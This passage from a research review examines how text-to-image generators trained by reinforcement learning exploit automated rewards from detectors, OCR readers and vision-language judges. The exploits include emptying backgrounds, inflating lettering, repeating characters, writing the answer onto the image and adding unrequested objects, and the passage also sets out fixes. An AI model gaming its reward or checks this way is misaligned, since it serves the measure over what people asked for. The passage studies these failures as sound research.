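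The original generator often combined the two objects into one scene. For "a dog right of a tie", it usually drew a dog wearing a tie. The detector found both objects in 30 of the 32 images but never in the requested arrangement. For "a book above a laptop", it drew a book lying on a laptop, often hiding it. The detector found both objects in only 12 images. The trained policy put a gap between the objects for both prompts.

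Much of this separation is an improvement. If the prompt asks for a tie to the left of a dog, a tie around the dog's neck is wrong. But a book resting on a laptop is a reasonable way to show a book above a laptop, and the reward gives that picture a low score when the book covers too much of the laptop. The generator can avoid that low score by keeping objects apart, even when people would accept an overlap.

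The exact-count rule is the relevant one for empty backgrounds. The training reward requires an exact count, but the official benchmark mostly does not, so comparing results under the two rules shows how many images fail only because they contain extra copies. Zhang and Liu found that this was true of 13% of images from the original generator and under 3% from the trained policies. On prompts for two objects, the original generator passed 78% of the time under the official rule and 50% under the exact one. After training with the penalty, it passed 99% of the time under the official rule and 95% under the exact one.

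This is direct evidence that the policy learned to leave out surplus objects. It does not fully explain why the rest of the background disappeared, because the reward penalises only extra copies of the objects in the prompt. A tree behind a bench brings no penalty if the prompt doesn't mention trees. Two further reasons can be inferred. The likely one is that clutter gives the detector more chances to make a mistake, for example by labelling a vase as a second cup. A plain background may also help with colour, since the detector's outline sometimes includes whatever is visible through a hole in an object.

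Large objects and odd proportions probably come from the confidence thresholds. Zhu and colleagues report that the reward code used in training keeps the benchmark's thresholds. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on models that revise their own images, uses the same thresholds and ignores any confidence below them, so an object just under the threshold is treated the same as one that is absent.

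Detectors generally find small objects harder to recognise than large ones. If the prompt asks for a wine glass and a bear, the generator can make the glass easier to detect by drawing it as tall as the bear, and the reward has no rule that compares their sizes. The position rule slightly discourages this, since larger boxes need a larger distance between their centres. *GDRO* shows these odd proportions in its sample images, but none of these studies measured object sizes before and after training, so the link between the reward and the proportions is also an inference.

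Flat drawings are the hardest result to explain by a bias in the detector. According to Zhu and colleagues, the detector learned from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, and Ghosh and colleagues listed clip art among the things it handles badly, so drawings should, if anything, have scored lower. A simpler explanation is that the reward has no term for texture or lighting, so the generator can drop both without lowering the reward as long as the shapes remain recognisable.

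The *GRPO-Guard* experiments fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues examined partly finished images from an over-optimised policy. In the early steps, the policy had already fixed a simple layout with only the main subjects, such as a dog and a table. In the later steps, the policy had lost much of the original generator's ability to add fine detail.

The reward also scores each picture separately, so the generator loses no reward by making the same picture again and again. Zhang and Liu measured how much eight images for the same prompt differed, using the distance between their DINOv2 features (numerical descriptions of an image's content). After training with the penalty, the average distance fell from 0.36 to 0.24, and on position prompts it fell from 0.39 to 0.22. Some of that fall is harmless, because the original generator's mistakes added to the variety. The policy trained without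 the penalty lost much more variety and gave every image the same pale background.

### A purple bear and the detector's labels

A policy can also adapt to how the detector divides objects into categories. When Zhang and Liu prompted the original generator with "a purple bear", it drew a purple toy. Every image failed because the detector has separate labels for "bear" and "teddy bear". The policy trained with the KL penalty kept drawing toys and also failed all 32 times. When they set the detector to look for a teddy bear instead, all the images they checked passed.

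The policy trained without the penalty drew the animal and passed all 32 times. It also satisfied "a brown orange" by drawing a dried slice. The original generator and the policy trained with the penalty both drew the fruit in its usual colour.

These examples are hard to classify as exploitation. A person who asks for a purple bear could be happy with either the toy or the animal, and a dried orange is a sensible answer to an odd request. In both cases, the policy switched to an interpretation of the prompt that the detector accepts. The KL penalty prevented this change because it penalizes any departure from the original generator, including a useful one.

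Training without the penalty also lowered the success rate by more than 10 percentage points on ten prompts, compared with one prompt with the penalty. For "a white sandwich", the original generator succeeded 28% of the time, the penalised policy 84% and the unpenalised policy 3%. These losses appear in the detector's scores for individual prompts, but a developer who looked only at the average would miss them, because the two policies' overall scores are almost identical.

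### Do the generators learn to count?

Image generators learn to count more accurately, as measured by the detector. Zhang and Liu found that accuracy on the official counting prompts rose from 55% to 94% with the KL penalty and to 96% without it. The training set had only 160 different counting prompts, so the generators had to apply the skill to combinations of objects and numbers they had not seen. Liu and colleagues also found some improvement on prompts for five and six objects after training on prompts for two to four.

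The detector that gave the reward also produced all these figures. It can count five giraffes as four if two of them merge into one box or a faint one scores below the counting threshold. It might also count four when one of them is only a head and neck, because that fragment may still score above the threshold.

The high threshold for counting makes this harder, because a fragment has to look convincing to be counted. But malformed objects can still pass detection. The reward that Hong and colleagues built on Grounding DINO usually gave clean and visibly distorted images the same score.

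The changes these studies document point towards cleaner images, with fewer surplus objects and more space between the rest. Well-separated objects are easier for both people and detectors to count, so much of the improvement is probably real. None of the studies shows a policy that learned to get the count right by producing merged, faint or fragmentary objects.

Partial credit for near misses also affects what a policy learns. Under Liu and colleagues' graded rule for "four giraffes", the fourth giraffe adds 0.25, no more than each of the first three. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* uses a stricter formula that keeps every failed image below 0.5. An image with three giraffes scores 0.375, and the fourth adds 0.625. This formula rewards the exact count much more, but the count still comes from the same detector.

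Someone would need to count the objects by hand in images from before and after training to find out whether such errors increase. Zhang and Liu say they had no human evaluation, and Liu and colleagues also relied on automatic measures.

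## What do image generators learn when a text reader gives the reward?

Image generators trained on an OCR reward learn to spell much better. They also learn to make text easy for a program to read, mostly by making it larger and straighter, and after long training the lettering can dominate the picture. The evidence is stronger than for counting because people judged the results in one experiment.

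### How lettering takes over the picture

*GDRO* trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO on about 19,700 text-rendering prompts and tested it on 1,024 others. The prompts describe scenes that contain written words, such as a highway billboard that reads "gas next exit 2 miles", with rolling hills and a clear blue sky behind it.

The original generator had an average OCR reward of 0.58. Flow-GRPO raised it to 0.87 after 160 steps and to 0.95 after 400. At 0.87, the text in the sample images was already so large that it displaced other things. One map had become a giant banner with nothing a map should contain. At 0.95, the text was even larger and most of the remaining detail was gone.

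UnifiedReward's ratings show part of this change:

| Stage of training | OCR reward | Alignment | Coherence | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.58 | 3.26 | 3.76 | 3.26 |
| After 160 steps | 0.87 | 3.29 | 3.73 | 3.18 |
| After 400 steps | 0.95 | 3.12 | 3.71 | 3.05 |

Alignment with the prompt rose at first because the words became correct, then fell below its starting point as the rest of the scene disappeared. A billboard picture can lose the hills and sky the prompt asked for without lowering its OCR reward.

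Small or tilted words are harder for the text reader to recognise, so they lose reward more often, even though the reward formula does not include text size or angle. In an example from *GDRO*, a generator trained with the paper's own method wrote the requested words correctly but at a steep slant. People could read them, but the OCR model could not read them properly and scored the image 0.50. The Flow-GRPO version of the same picture had larger, level text and scored 1.0, although the lettering dominated the image and the scene had lost detail.

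Training magnifies this kind of mistake. Suppose that all 24 images in a group spell the word correctly, but the text reader gives only 0.5 to the four with the most slanted text. The other 20 images then get an advantage of about +0.45, and those four get about −2.2. The update pushes the policy strongly away from slanted text, even though users often want it, for example when they ask for a word on the side of a car parked at an angle.

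### What people noticed

*GDRO* also includes a user study in which 21 people judged 20 sets of four images. Each set had one image from the original FLUX.1, one from each of the two Flow-GRPO stages, and one from a generator trained with the paper's own method, also called GDRO. For each set, people chose separate winners for text accuracy, match to the prompt and general quality. They could declare a tie, but only between the trained generators.

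| Vote | Text accuracy | Match to prompt | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1 | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| Flow-GRPO, reward 0.87 | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, reward 0.95 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| GDRO method, reward 0.87 | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Tie between the trained generators | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

On text accuracy, most votes were ties between the trained generators. The tie option excluded the original generator, which won only 1.9% of the time, and this suggests that training improved the spelling. But people could rarely tell the generator that scored 0.95 from the two that scored 0.87, so the last 0.08 of reward seems to have brought little extra accuracy that a person would notice. Part of that 0.08 probably came from making correct text easier for the OCR model to read.

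The original generator won 33% of the quality votes, while the one at 0.95 won 8%. A four-way vote can exaggerate such a gap, because the two Flow-GRPO generators may have taken votes from each other, but even together they won only 26%. On match to the prompt, their combined share was about the same as the original's. With only 20 sets of images, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap in quality votes between the original and the generator at 0.95 is unlikely to be due to which sets were chosen.

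The GDRO method reached the same reward as the earlier Flow-GRPO stage and won about as many quality votes as the original generator. It trains the policy to favour the higher-reward images in a fixed collection, which the original generator made in advance with 16 images for each prompt. Using a fixed collection may be why GDRO avoids giant lettering. In Flow-GRPO, each slightly larger word earns a reward and becomes the starting point for the next group of images. GDRO never scores the policy's own new images, so text can't grow from one round to the next in the same way.

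Training on stored images doesn't fully remove the problem. When the researchers halved the strength of the term that keeps the policy near the reference model, the reward rose to almost 0.85 in about 100 steps, and then the images degraded.

### What legible text costs

Several other experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Liu and colleagues trained it on 20,000 text prompts written by GPT-4o, with and without a KL penalty. Bergmeister and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO's published results with three faster algorithms: their own Reinforce Adjoint Matching (RAM), DiffusionNFT and AWM. Both teams measured quality on a separate set of prompts, DrawBench.

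| Policy | OCR reward | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.59 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| Flow-GRPO without KL penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| RAM | 0.97 | 5.23 | 3.90 | 0.44 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.96 | 4.87 | 3.01 | −0.97 |
| AWM | 0.97 | 5.01 | 2.83 | −0.85 |

The first three rows come from Liu and colleagues. Bergmeister and colleagues got slightly different values for the original generator, including 0.56 for the OCR reward and 0.82 for ImageReward.

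As with the detector reward, the KL penalty barely reduced the reward and preserved quality on other prompts. Without it, every quality score fell, though less than in the GenEval run without a penalty. Good DrawBench scores don't show whether the policy trained with the penalty still draws a full scene around the words when a prompt asks for text.

On text, RAM reached 0.97 while ImageReward fell by about half. This drop is harder to blame on the algorithm, because ImageReward rose when RAM trained on GenEval. Bergmeister and colleagues conclude that the OCR reward pushes generators to give up visual quality for legibility. They add that stopping RAM earlier, or giving the OCR reward less weight, leads to better pictures but a lower OCR reward.

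DiffusionNFT and AWM reached similar rewards with far worse pictures. Part of that difference may again come from sampling, since only RAM kept classifier-free guidance on. Every model was also trained until its reward stopped rising, and *GDRO*'s user study is evidence against that practice. In this table, raising the reward from 0.92 to 0.97 appears to greatly reduce picture quality, but the size of the loss is uncertain because the scores come from different algorithms rather than successive stages of one run.

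Wang and colleagues trained the same generator with Flow-GRPO and no KL penalty, and followed a single run over time. In their sample images, the text grew until the generator produced correct words and little else. The scenes became simpler, and the images looked more alike and matched the rest of the prompt far less. They did not measure how much of the image the text covered.

Their scores do show damage beyond the text prompts. After 480 steps, the OCR reward had risen from 0.58 to 0.94, while ImageReward had fallen from 1.06 to 0.82. Learning to write had also made the policy worse at drawing the right objects, colours and positions, so its accuracy on GenEval had fallen from 63% to 52%. FLUX.1-dev, trained with DanceGRPO until its OCR reward reached 0.90, lost less. Its GenEval score stayed at 63% and its ImageReward fell from 1.01 to 0.93. Some of DanceGRPO's images had visible horizontal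 and vertical stripes.

GRPO-Guard, the modified algorithm in that study, repairs the cap on how far one update can move the policy. Wang and colleagues found that the usual cap almost never restrained updates towards high-scoring images. With the repaired cap, Stable Diffusion reached an OCR reward of 0.93, while its ImageReward stayed at 1.06 and its GenEval accuracy rose slightly to 65%. They also tested GRPO-Guard and standard Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.04). The penalty slowed Flow-GRPO substantially, and GRPO-Guard performed better.

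These results show that much of the damage is avoidable at a reward of about 0.93. But GRPO-Guard does not change the reward, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot remove exploitation caused by the reward's limits. Large, level text would still score higher than small, slanted text.

### Many copies of one letter

Generators can also earn reward by repeating the text, a problem developers saw before Flow-GRPO existed. In *Towards Visual Text Design Transfer Across Languages*, Choi, Chung and colleagues (2024) trained a generator to draw single letters in the style of a film poster, such as a Korean character in the style of an English title. Their first reward was the probability that an OCR model assigned to the correct character. The generator learned to fill the image with many small copies of that character.

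The researchers do not explain why copies scored better than one large letter. One possible reason is that the reward model read very large characters poorly, which would have made small copies easier for it to recognise. The researchers had to shrink the finished images to 25 by 25 pixels for evaluation because OCR models could not interpret larger letters, and the reward model may have had the same weakness. If so, this exploit would be the reverse of FLUX.1's giant lettering, with each policy moving towards the size its reader handles best.

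To stop the copying, Choi and colleagues multiplied the reward by a penalty on the number of characters:

r = p · e^−(n − 1)

Here p is the OCR model's probability for the correct character and n is the number of characters it detects. An image with one detected character gets the full reward, while two characters get 37% of it, three get 14% and four get 5%. A single letter that the OCR model recognises with 40% probability therefore gets a higher reward than two copies that it recognises with 99% probability.

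With this reward, a separate OCR model's accuracy in reading the letters rose from 45% to 72% for English, from 40% to 75% for Chinese and from 22% to 66% for Korean. Similarity to the reference style barely changed. Using a separate reader strengthens the test, since a gain that depended on the quirks of the first reader would be less likely to carry over. But the comparison is between the full training stage and no reinforcement learning. There is no run with the reward but without the penalty, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from stopping the copies.

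The penalty also relies on the same OCR model to count the characters, so a copy that the model fails to detect is not penalized. The formula fits only this task, where the right number of characters is always one. For longer text, a developer who uses the substring version of the OCR reward needs another guard against repetition.

### Malformed letters that a reader accepts

A text reader can also make the reward too high. *TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which ordinary readers miss letters with missing strokes, extra strokes, blur or distortion. A reader may use learned language patterns to fill in the right letter when a familiar word contains a broken one, which gives the image credit for a letter the generator failed to draw. It may also ignore text that is too blurred to read, which can hide unwanted scribbles that would otherwise increase the edit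 distance.

Text readers behave this way because developers train them to recognise partly hidden words, such as a word on a street sign behind a branch. When a text reader gives an image generator's reward, the same ability lets it recognise badly drawn words, so the reward doesn't penalise the fault that training is supposed to remove.

The researchers tested how well models could detect malformed characters in generated images. A model was counted as correct on an image if it found between 0.7 and about 1.4 times as many malformed characters as human annotators had marked. They summarised the results as an F1 score, which combines the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of real cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

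| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| PP-OCRv5 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| TextPecker, built on Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.86 | 0.93 |

PP-OCRv5, a conventional text reader, scored near zero partly because such programs have no standard way to report a badly formed letter. The low scores of the general models are more informative, because the researchers had told them to mark malformed characters. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

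TextPecker is a version of Qwen3-VL trained on about 1.4 million examples. Some came from generated images in which annotators had marked each malformed character. Others came from a program that split Chinese characters into strokes and then deleted, swapped or inserted some of the strokes. The program was necessary because annotators could not cover all the ways that thousands of Chinese characters might go wrong.

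The test images came from the same kinds of sources as the training images, which favours TextPecker. A version built on another model, InternVL3, also did fairly well on images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a generator absent from the training set. It scored 0.75 on ordinary lettering and 0.57 on heavily stylised lettering, where a missing stroke may be deliberate.

### A reward for the shape of letters

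The TextPecker reward is the average of two parts. The first measures the letters' shape:

shape score = 1 − 5 · (malformed characters / all characters), with a minimum of 0

The factor of 5 gives rare faults a large effect on the score. In a 20-letter slogan, one malformed letter lowers this score to 0.75, and four lower it to 0. Without the factor, the scores would be 0.95 and 0.80. A good generator makes few such errors, so its images would then differ little in score.

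The second part of the score compares words. It pairs each requested word with the most similar word in the image and adds up the spelling differences within the pairs. It then adds 1 for every unpaired word, divides the total by the number of words in the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1. If the target is SPEED and the image reads SPEED SPEED, one word is unpaired, and this part of the score is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. That is halfway between the scores from the two ordinary OCR rules.

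A text reader may return the words on a poster in a different order from the prompt, and plain edit distance then penalises an image that has every word right. Matching by word also avoids this problem, because the new score ignores order. But by this formula, a headline that reads MAN BITES DOG gets full marks when the prompt asked for DOG BITES MAN.

The team trained each of three generators twice with Flow-GRPO, once with an ordinary OCR reward and once with the TextPecker reward. All runs had a KL penalty. The first two result columns below use TextPecker's judgments of images for 314 English prompts. The last column is the text score of OneIG, an existing benchmark that uses other text readers.

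| Generator | Reward | Letter shape | Match to requested words | OneIG text score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | None | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| FLUX.1-dev | OCR | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| FLUX.1-dev | TextPecker | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | OCR | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | TextPecker | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
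| Qwen-Image | None | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Qwen-Image | OCR | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen-Image | TextPecker | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

The most surprising result is that training on the ordinary OCR reward raised FLUX.1's shape score from 0.67 to 0.98, even though that reward misses many malformed letters. Malformed letters became much rarer, when they should have become more common if the policy had learned to exploit the reader's errors. This is probably because a well-formed letter is still the most reliable way to get a correct reading, even if the reader sometimes accepts a bad one. Larger text may also help, because it gives the generator more pixels for each stroke.

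The OCR reward is therefore better described as failing to remove malformed letters than as causing them. In the examples from Qwen-Image, small and dense text stayed blurred or wavy after OCR training but became cleaner with the TextPecker reward. The difference is clearest in Chinese, where the shape score rose from 0.93 to 0.95 with the OCR reward and to 0.97 with TextPecker, which left about 40% fewer malformed characters than OCR training did.

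TextPecker supplied both the reward and the first two sets of scores, so those scores could rise because a generator had adapted to TextPecker's errors. OneIG's readers provide a separate check, though they probably also miss malformed letters, as text readers usually do. On OneIG, the TextPecker reward was clearly better than the OCR reward for FLUX.1 and about the same for the other two generators.

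On another benchmark, CVTG-2K, the two kinds of measurement disagree. For Stable Diffusion, the benchmark's own readers scored the policy trained with TextPecker at 0.60 and the one trained with OCR at 0.51. TextPecker's word-matching score reversed the order, at 0.59 and 0.67. Zhu, Liu and colleagues suggest that ordinary text readers overrate text with malformed letters, but this is hard to reconcile with the two policies' nearly identical shape scores (0.944 and 0.943). A person would have to read the images to settle which policy wrote better.

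The researchers also changed the FLUX.1 reward one part at a time. Switching from plain edit distance to word matching, with the same OCR program, raised the word-matching score from 0.60 to 0.64 and did not change the shape score. The largest gain came from replacing the OCR program with TextPecker, which does not count malformed letters as correct. This raised word matching to 0.70. Adding the separate shape score raised it to 0.72.

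TextPecker also barely slowed training. On Stable Diffusion, 100 steps took 5.5 hours with it and 5.4 hours with PP-OCRv5. Its weakness with decorative lettering could matter more in practice. If it marks deliberately unusual lettering as an error, training will push the generator towards plainer fonts, just as an ordinary reader pushes it away from slanted text. The team lists artistic text as an unsolved problem but does not measure whether fonts become plainer during training.

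### Protecting the rest of the picture

A better text reader still scores only the text. Zhu, Liu and colleagues state that training on text rewards alone, including their own, inevitably lowers a generator's visual quality. In a second set of experiments, they gave the two TextPecker scores 70% of the total weight and split the rest between PickScore and an aesthetic score. They also used GRPO-Guard's repaired cap and a revised KL penalty.

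Text accuracy stayed high in this setting. For Qwen-Image on the English prompts, the word-matching score rose from 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.81 when an ordinary OCR reward replaced the two TextPecker scores. But the tables for these runs report only text scores, so they do not show how much picture quality the extra rewards preserved. The runs also used all three safeguards together, so the effect of each one cannot be separated.

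In *VAR RL Done Right*, Sun, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained NextFlow, a generator that builds an image as a series of grids, from very coarse to fine, and fills in each grid all at once. Their method marks the parts of the output that determine the reward, such as the predicted boxes around detected items, traces those areas back through the coarser grids, and concentrates the training updates there.

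With a text reward, this method should direct learning towards the lettering and disturb the background less. Sun and colleagues introduced it to make training more stable and did not present it as a defence against exploitation. It also has no obvious way to stop the text from growing, because larger lettering produces a larger marked area. Sun and colleagues found that most of the benefit of training came from the coarser grids, up to a resolution of 256 by 256 pixels. Those early grids probably also determine how much of the picture the words will occupy.

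## How are question-answering models and vision-language judges exploited?

Generators trained with rewards from question-answering models and vision-language judges often follow prompts better. But some have learned to write the answer on the picture, and others add unrequested objects that make a concept easier to recognise. Developers can ask these judges almost anything, so the exploits depend on the question and vary more than those against text readers, which check only lettering.

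### How a caption earned the reward for counting

In the experiment that produced the eight turtles, LLaVA described each picture in answer to a question such as "what is happening in this image?" Black and colleagues then compared the description with the prompt using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning.

BERTScore uses a language model to convert each word of both texts into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. For every word in the prompt, it finds the most similar word in the description. The reward is the average of these best matches:

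r = (1/n) · Σ_p max_d sim(p, d)

Here n is the number of words in the prompt, p is a word in the prompt, d is a word in the description, and sim is the similarity between p and d. This version of BERTScore measures recall, which is how much of the prompt the description covers.

Suppose the prompt is "six turtles" and LLaVA describes the picture as "eight turtles". The word "turtles" has an almost exact match. The best match for "six" is "eight", which is also a small number, so the score falls only a little. If the description is "six turtles with writing above them", both words in the prompt have close matches. The extra words don't lower the score, because recall measures only how well the prompt's words are matched in the description.

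Black and colleagues divide each prompt's scores by their usual spread before updating the policy, so even the small gap between "six" and "eight" can produce a large update.

The policy learned to get the right number into LLaVA's description by writing it on the picture. Even garbled lettering such as "sixx ttutttas" was enough. The researchers call this a typographic attack, in which writing in an image makes a vision model misread what the image shows. This one emerged from training without anyone designing it. Black and colleagues show examples but do not report how often it happened.

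### Why did the animals become cartoons?

The same reward worked much better on activity prompts, which combined 45 common animals with riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. The original generator never succeeded on "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would have given the policy no successes to learn from. The policy improved on it because it also learned from easier prompts.

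The accompanying drift towards cartoons could have come from the generator's original training images or from LLaVA recognising cartoons more easily. Black and colleagues did not test this, but someone could compare the rewards for equally correct cartoons and photographs of the same scenes. If the cartoons scored higher, LLaVA would be at least part of the cause, whereas equal scores would make the original training images the likelier explanation.

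In a separate experiment, they rewarded the same generator with a predictor of aesthetic quality, and its outputs also shifted from naturalistic pictures to drawings. The highest-rated images in that predictor's training data were mostly artwork. This shows that a grader's biases can change a generator's style, which makes LLaVA's influence plausible, but the evidence is only indirect because the LLaVA reward did not measure beauty.

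### What newer judges reward

There is little direct evidence on VQAScore as a training reward. Hong and colleagues used VQAScore only to monitor the Janus-Pro generator while training it on other rewards. VQAScore did not rise consistently with any of these rewards, even a detector or a judge of prompt faithfulness. There is more evidence on UnifiedReward and on checklists answered by Qwen models.

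In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO on 5,000 prompts. They used UnifiedReward as the reward in one run and HPSv2, which predicts human preferences between images, in another. They then measured prompt faithfulness on UniGenBench, which has 600 prompts and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

| Reward | UniGenBench | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Visible fault |
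|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 61.3 | 1.27 | 6.13 | |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 1.34 | 6.20 | Oversaturated colours |
| UnifiedReward | 63.6 | 1.38 | 6.31 | Unnaturally dark images |

When the policy was trained on UnifiedReward, the score rose throughout training while the sample images grew steadily darker. The policy still followed prompts slightly better than the original generator, and its ImageReward and aesthetic scores also rose. Either the darkening was mild in most images, or these two quality scores do not penalise it. The evidence for this exploit therefore comes from looking at the sample images, and Wang, Li and colleagues do not report how people rated the images.

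A checklist should leave less room for such drift because each question is about something specific in the prompt. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested a checklist reward in *Arena-T2I Hard*, with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge. When they trained FLUX.1-dev on this reward alone, its checklist score rose by 6.8% and its PickScore fell by 2.5%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the checklist score rose by 8%, but neither of the two preference scores they tracked improved. These are mild side effects, and a flat preference score is not evidence of exploitation.

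The results were much worse for FLUX.2-dev. Ban and colleagues trained it on a similar checklist, with the newer Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, and saved five versions during training. The best version beat the original generator in only 36.6% of comparisons judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash and 36.7% of those judged by GPT-5.4. Its images had lost detail, and some no longer had the style or scenery that the prompt asked for.

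The missing style is surprising, because the checklist includes questions about style. One possible reason is that each of the 18 questions carries little weight. Failing one about style lowers the score by only about 0.06, and a plainer picture may raise it by more than that if several objects become easier to recognise. Ban and colleagues do not report which questions the policy failed, so this explanation is untested.

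### The wooden horse that should have been steam

Checklists can also encourage a generator to add objects. One prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam rising from a cup of tea. After training on both a checklist and a preference reward, FLUX.2-dev also put a solid wooden toy horse on the table. Ban and colleagues attribute this to the policy over-satisfying the prompt by inserting objects that make the required concepts easier to recognise.

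The checklist's structure helps explain why. If the judge fails to detect a horse in the steam, the question of whether the horse exists scores "no", and so does every question that depends on it. A solid horse is much more likely to get a "yes" on that first question. No question on the faithfulness checklist penalises a solid horse either, because the questions cover only what the prompt mentions or implies.

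In the turtle example, LLaVA gave the wrong number. Here, the judge could correctly answer that the image contained a toy horse. The fault was in the question, which did not ask whether the horse appeared only in the steam. The checklist may not have been the only cause, however, because the preference reward also encouraged embellishment.

### Why did HPSv3 reward an unrequested person?

In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) found another unrequested addition. Their prompt asked only for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball, but after 500 training steps with HPSv3 as the reward, the policy added a person and still received a high score.

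HPSv3 is built on a vision-language model and predicts how much people would like an image overall, rather than answering questions about the prompt. Its predictions are based on about a million human comparisons that covered both beauty and faithfulness to the prompt, so an attractive person in the image can make up for a departure from the prompt. The high score could even accurately predict what many people would choose.

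This is a different kind of failure from a wrong answer to a faithfulness question, because a model that predicted overall preference more accurately might still score the picture with the person higher. The developer would have to measure unrequested additions separately.

Other preference rewards have had similar effects. *E-GRPO* (2026) reports that training on HPS and CLIP together occasionally added human faces or humanoid shapes to images, including for the prompt "A jellyfish sleeping in a space station pod." This happened even though CLIP compares the image with the prompt.

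Training on preferences can also change an image's style. In Ban and colleagues' runs with a combined reward, the policy produced photorealistic pictures for some prompts that asked for an illustrator's storybook style. The researchers treat this as an exploit of the preference reward. The drift in 2023 was in the opposite direction, towards cartoons, so reward models do not all seem to favour the same style.

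The evidence on whether training on HPSv3 makes generators follow prompts less well is mixed. Ban, Xie and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 alone. Its HPSv3 score rose by 33%, while its checklist score fell by about 14%. Kao and colleagues also trained this generator on HPSv3. Its score on short UniGenBench++ prompts fell from 61.0 to 58.8, but its score on short prompts from TIIF, another benchmark of prompt following, rose from 65.3 to 68.8. So the snowball picture shows how this reward can fail, but it doesn't show that every generator trained on it follows prompts less well.

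### Do yes/no verdicts stop a policy from chasing tiny gains?

A reward based on the probability of "yes" can keep changing the policy after every image in a group satisfies its prompt, as in the earlier example with scores of 0.98 and 0.96. A binary verdict should stop changing the policy at that point, which suggests it would be harder to exploit.

Wang, Li and colleagues call the result of such tiny differences an illusory advantage and attribute it to dividing by the group's standard deviation. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) makes the same argument about CLIP and a later version of HPSv2, which often give nearly identical scores to images made for the same prompt.

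This division also makes it harder for the KL penalty to restrain the policy. As the scores in a group became more similar, the reward would normally lose influence relative to the penalty, but the division keeps the reward at full influence even when the remaining differences are meaningless.

This reasoning is sound, but it does not show that illusory advantages caused the dark images. Wang, Li and colleagues tried to remove the problem by comparing images in pairs and using each image's win rate as its reward. The resulting policy scored 69.5 on UniGenBench, compared with 63.6 for the policy trained on UnifiedReward, and its sample images did not darken.

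But win rates can also exaggerate small differences. If a judge ranks eight nearly identical images in a consistent order, their win rates run from 0 to 1, just as they would for eight very different images. The improvement may have come from more reliable comparisons instead. The researchers also used a different judge, UnifiedReward-Think, for the pairs, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the judge from that of the scoring method.

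Training on graded scores has also succeeded. Kao and colleagues rewarded Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a weighted sum of "yes" probabilities from Qwen3-VL-8B. The generator's score on short TIIF prompts rose from 65.3 to 71.6 when they derived the questions from HPSv3's preference data. In a separate test, 30 people chose among images from the original generator and three trained ones for 20 prompts, and they picked the one trained on "yes" probabilities 44.8% of the time, against 25% expected by chance. Graded scores can therefore produce real improvements, although this run does not show whether binary verdicts would have done better.

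Some graded scores also behave much like binary ones. ORM, a fine-tuned judge that calculates its score from the probabilities of particular answers, gave both images the same score in 149 of Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs of clean and distorted images. For the prompt about a handbag to the left of a toaster, however, it gave the clean image 0.60 and the distorted one 1.0. If these two images were in the same training group, the score would push the policy towards the distorted one.

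### How binary verdicts can still be exploited

A checklist turns many binary verdicts into a graded score. Training on a prompt stops only when every image in the group gets the same total, which may be rare even if every image is correct. If a judge answers each of 18 questions correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, all 432 answers for a group of 24 images will be correct only about 1.3% of the time.

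One wrong "no" is enough to change the policy. If 23 images pass every question and the judge wrongly fails the 24th on one question, that image gets an advantage of −4.8 and the rest get about +0.2. The judge's error rate is also probably higher than 1%, since Qwen3.5-27B agreed with a human annotator on 91.9% of the 1,810 questions in Ban, Xie and colleagues' test.

A judge's random errors should mostly cancel out over many groups, but its systematic errors will push the policy in a consistent direction, even when the judge only answers "yes" or "no". For example, if it fails to recognise a horse made of steam more often than one made of wood, training will keep pushing the policy towards wood.

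A wrong "yes" can be even more harmful because it gives full credit for a failure. In the clearest example, from robot control, *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy on an assembly task using only yes-or-no verdicts from a vision-language model. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The judge had marked many failed attempts as successes.

Using the probability behind a verdict can help reduce such errors. *VLAW* (2026), also a study of robots, found that Qwen3-VL-4B was too optimistic when asked directly for a yes or no. Accepting an attempt only when the probability of "yes" was above 0.8 led to far fewer false successes, though the final verdict was still binary. The study did not test whether an image generator would learn to exceed the threshold without improving its images.

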